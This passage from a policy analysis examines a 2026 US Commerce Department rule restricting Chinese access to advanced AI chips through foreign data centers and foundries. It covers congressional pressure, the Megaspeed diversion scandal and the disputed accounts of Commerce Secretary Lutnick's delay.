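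The largest exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same national security threat. But the companies that run the largest ones in China also develop AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator renting thousands of Blackwells to a company like ByteDance would have to ask what it was using them for and rely on its answer.

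### What became of the June demands

The senators had made four main requests in June. By December 5, BIS and the Senate had done the following about them:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear guidance on Chinese companies abroad (Warren and Kim, June 1) | Largely met, mostly by guidance that BIS had issued the day before |
| Testimony from Lutnick (Warren and Kim, June 1) | Not yet met; he had agreed to appear on December 17 |
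| Action on chips made to order for Chinese subsidiaries (Banks and Kim, June 8) | Partly met by the November rule |
| Banking Committee votes on chip bills (Warren, June 11) | Not met; three chip measures were waiting in the defense bill |

The senators deserve little credit for the first result. The November rule also properly updated the regulations. The senators had complained about the lack of such an update but had not directly asked for one. The rule did less to clarify what BIS had been enforcing in the meantime.

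The November rule met part of the Banks and Kim request. The May guidance had already dealt with declared subsidiaries. For front companies, the rule met the request only if the designer was in Malaysia, Singapore or another listed country. BIS took just over five months to issue the rule, though a page of guidance in June could have covered every country.

Warren's later demand for records had no visible result. Nobody in the government has published an estimate of how many chips, if any, Chinese subsidiaries bought without a license.

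But the senators got some things they hadn't asked for in June. The license requirement for the five countries covers finished chips as well as custom ones, so it also works against the smuggling through Southeast Asia that Banks and Warren wrote about in March. The licensing pause they wanted for the region would now have much more effect. The data center control does much of what the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS do.

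### Megaspeed and the dispute over Lutnick

The rule came out during the Megaspeed scandal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Much of that would have been legal before November 19. The suspicion is that chips also went to China itself, which would violate export controls. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated the company over "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

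*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report of November 11, blames Lutnick for Commerce's delay in restricting Megaspeed. It cites six unnamed "high-level sources" who had been briefed on the discussions or, in some cases, heard them. The sources said that Trump approved action against suspected diverters of Nvidia chips three times in 2026, in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler held it up.

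According to the sources, the dispute began with a highly classified memo in May about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. After Trump and others saw the memo, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, intelligence director Jay Clayton and White House officials reportedly pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, but the two refused.

The sources told Caputo and Curi that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room on November 5, and that the other officials present sided with Bessent. Lutnick said he needed to check with the President, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was already doing the things he feared. Trump told them to go ahead, and outside the office Lutnick allegedly offered to "develop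 some options and come back".

Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Her denial is narrow, but the Axios account is told from the point of view of the officials who won the argument in front of the President, and they aren't neutral witnesses to the motives of the colleague they beat.

The general claim of delay has better support than the details. ABC News reports that Bessent himself said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia chip exports to Megaspeed. On November 16, Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," Trump said. He was leaving that day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

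Trump's remark makes Lutnick look less like a rogue official than the Axios account does. Trump evidently shared Lutnick's worry about a trade war, at least some of the time. If Trump approved action in May and saw none by August, he could have insisted on it. Caputo and Curi themselves call Trump "the ultimate decider".

Commerce defended itself more fully that evening in a joint statement with the Justice Department. According to the two departments, Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents made on-site checks with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

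This answers the charge that Commerce had ignored Megaspeed, but it doesn't really answer Bessent. An agency can investigate a company and restrict it at the same time, and the statement doesn't explain the seventeen-month wait after the site visits. One possible reason is that prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alarm a suspect. Another is that a restriction would have been less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, though other suppliers could still have sold it servers.

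### Why the rule came in November

In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their regulations. The sentence reads as though Commerce wanted to distance itself from the rule, and it fits the Axios account of Bessent overruling Lutnick better than anything Commerce had said publicly before.

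A few days earlier, the department had seemed more willing to acknowledge the rule as its own. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and said the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

The scandal very likely explains the rule's date. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The data center control closely matches Megaspeed's business, and the company had operations in two of the five newly listed countries. But the rule differs somewhat from what Trump reportedly approved on November 5, which was action against particular companies suspected of diverting chips.

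The scandal is less convincing as an explanation for the whole rule. Only eleven days passed between the Oval Office meeting and the release, and the rule amends ten parts of the EAR, so officials must have had much of the text already. BIS had been planning to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule since 2025 and sent a rule on the subject to the White House for review in February 2026, so the rescission didn't depend on the scandal or a senator's letter. Hawkins had also reported in June that BIS had twice drafted regulations that would have removed the confusion over subsidiaries. It isn't clear how much of these drafts ended up in the November text.

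If the Axios sources are right, Bessent and others inside the administration were pressing Lutnick in May or soon after, so they did not need Warren and Kim to tell them that chips were leaking to China. The Axios account does not mention the senators. Congress had been working on remote access even longer, since Lawler introduced his bill in 2025.

The senators have the best claim to credit for the foundry change. Megaspeed rented out finished Nvidia chips, and the published allegations don't mention ordering custom dies from TSMC, so an official writing a quick response to that scandal would have had no reason to reopen the rules on transistor counts. Banks and Kim, Warren, Moolenaar and Young Kim had all raised the foundry problem with BIS between June and August, and the rule addresses the version they cared about, a disguised company in a third country. BIS may have been working on it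 anyway, since it had probably drafted an answer about foundries by mid-June, but by then McGuire had made the problem public and Banks and Kim had written their letter.

The rule therefore probably had several causes. BIS had old plans to clean up the regulations, Treasury and the National Security Council wanted tougher controls than Lutnick did, and the Megaspeed affair made further delay too damaging. The campaign over foundries probably helped add one more item to the list, in a weaker form than Moolenaar had proposed. Lawmakers may also have influenced the rule less directly. Morrison Foerster sets it in the context of predicted "intense congressional oversight", and two weeks after an election that gave Democrats the Senate, Commerce could expect Warren to be asking the questions in January.

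### Industry's response and the first weeks

The foundry change caused immediate concern in South Korea. 이 reports that the 24 approved packaging companies include six Korean ones, among them Samsung, Nepes and Doosan Tesna. These companies and Samsung's foundry could quickly handle orders from small designers without BIS approval, but they have lost that option for customers in the five countries. The change mainly burdens companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. For example, a small Singaporean firm designing a networking chip on an advanced process now has to seek BIS approval even if its chip is nowhere near the limit. Some of these customers will presumably give up or go to bigger partners.

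American law firms mostly told clients to check their customers and prepare comments. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests addressing the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. Governments initially said less. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on November 17 that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

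As of December 5, the rule was still in force. BIS had posted frequently asked questions and the reporting instructions for sales to American companies on its website. The first hard test will come in February, when data centers with large Chinese customers will need licenses to keep serving them and BIS will have to decide how many to grant.
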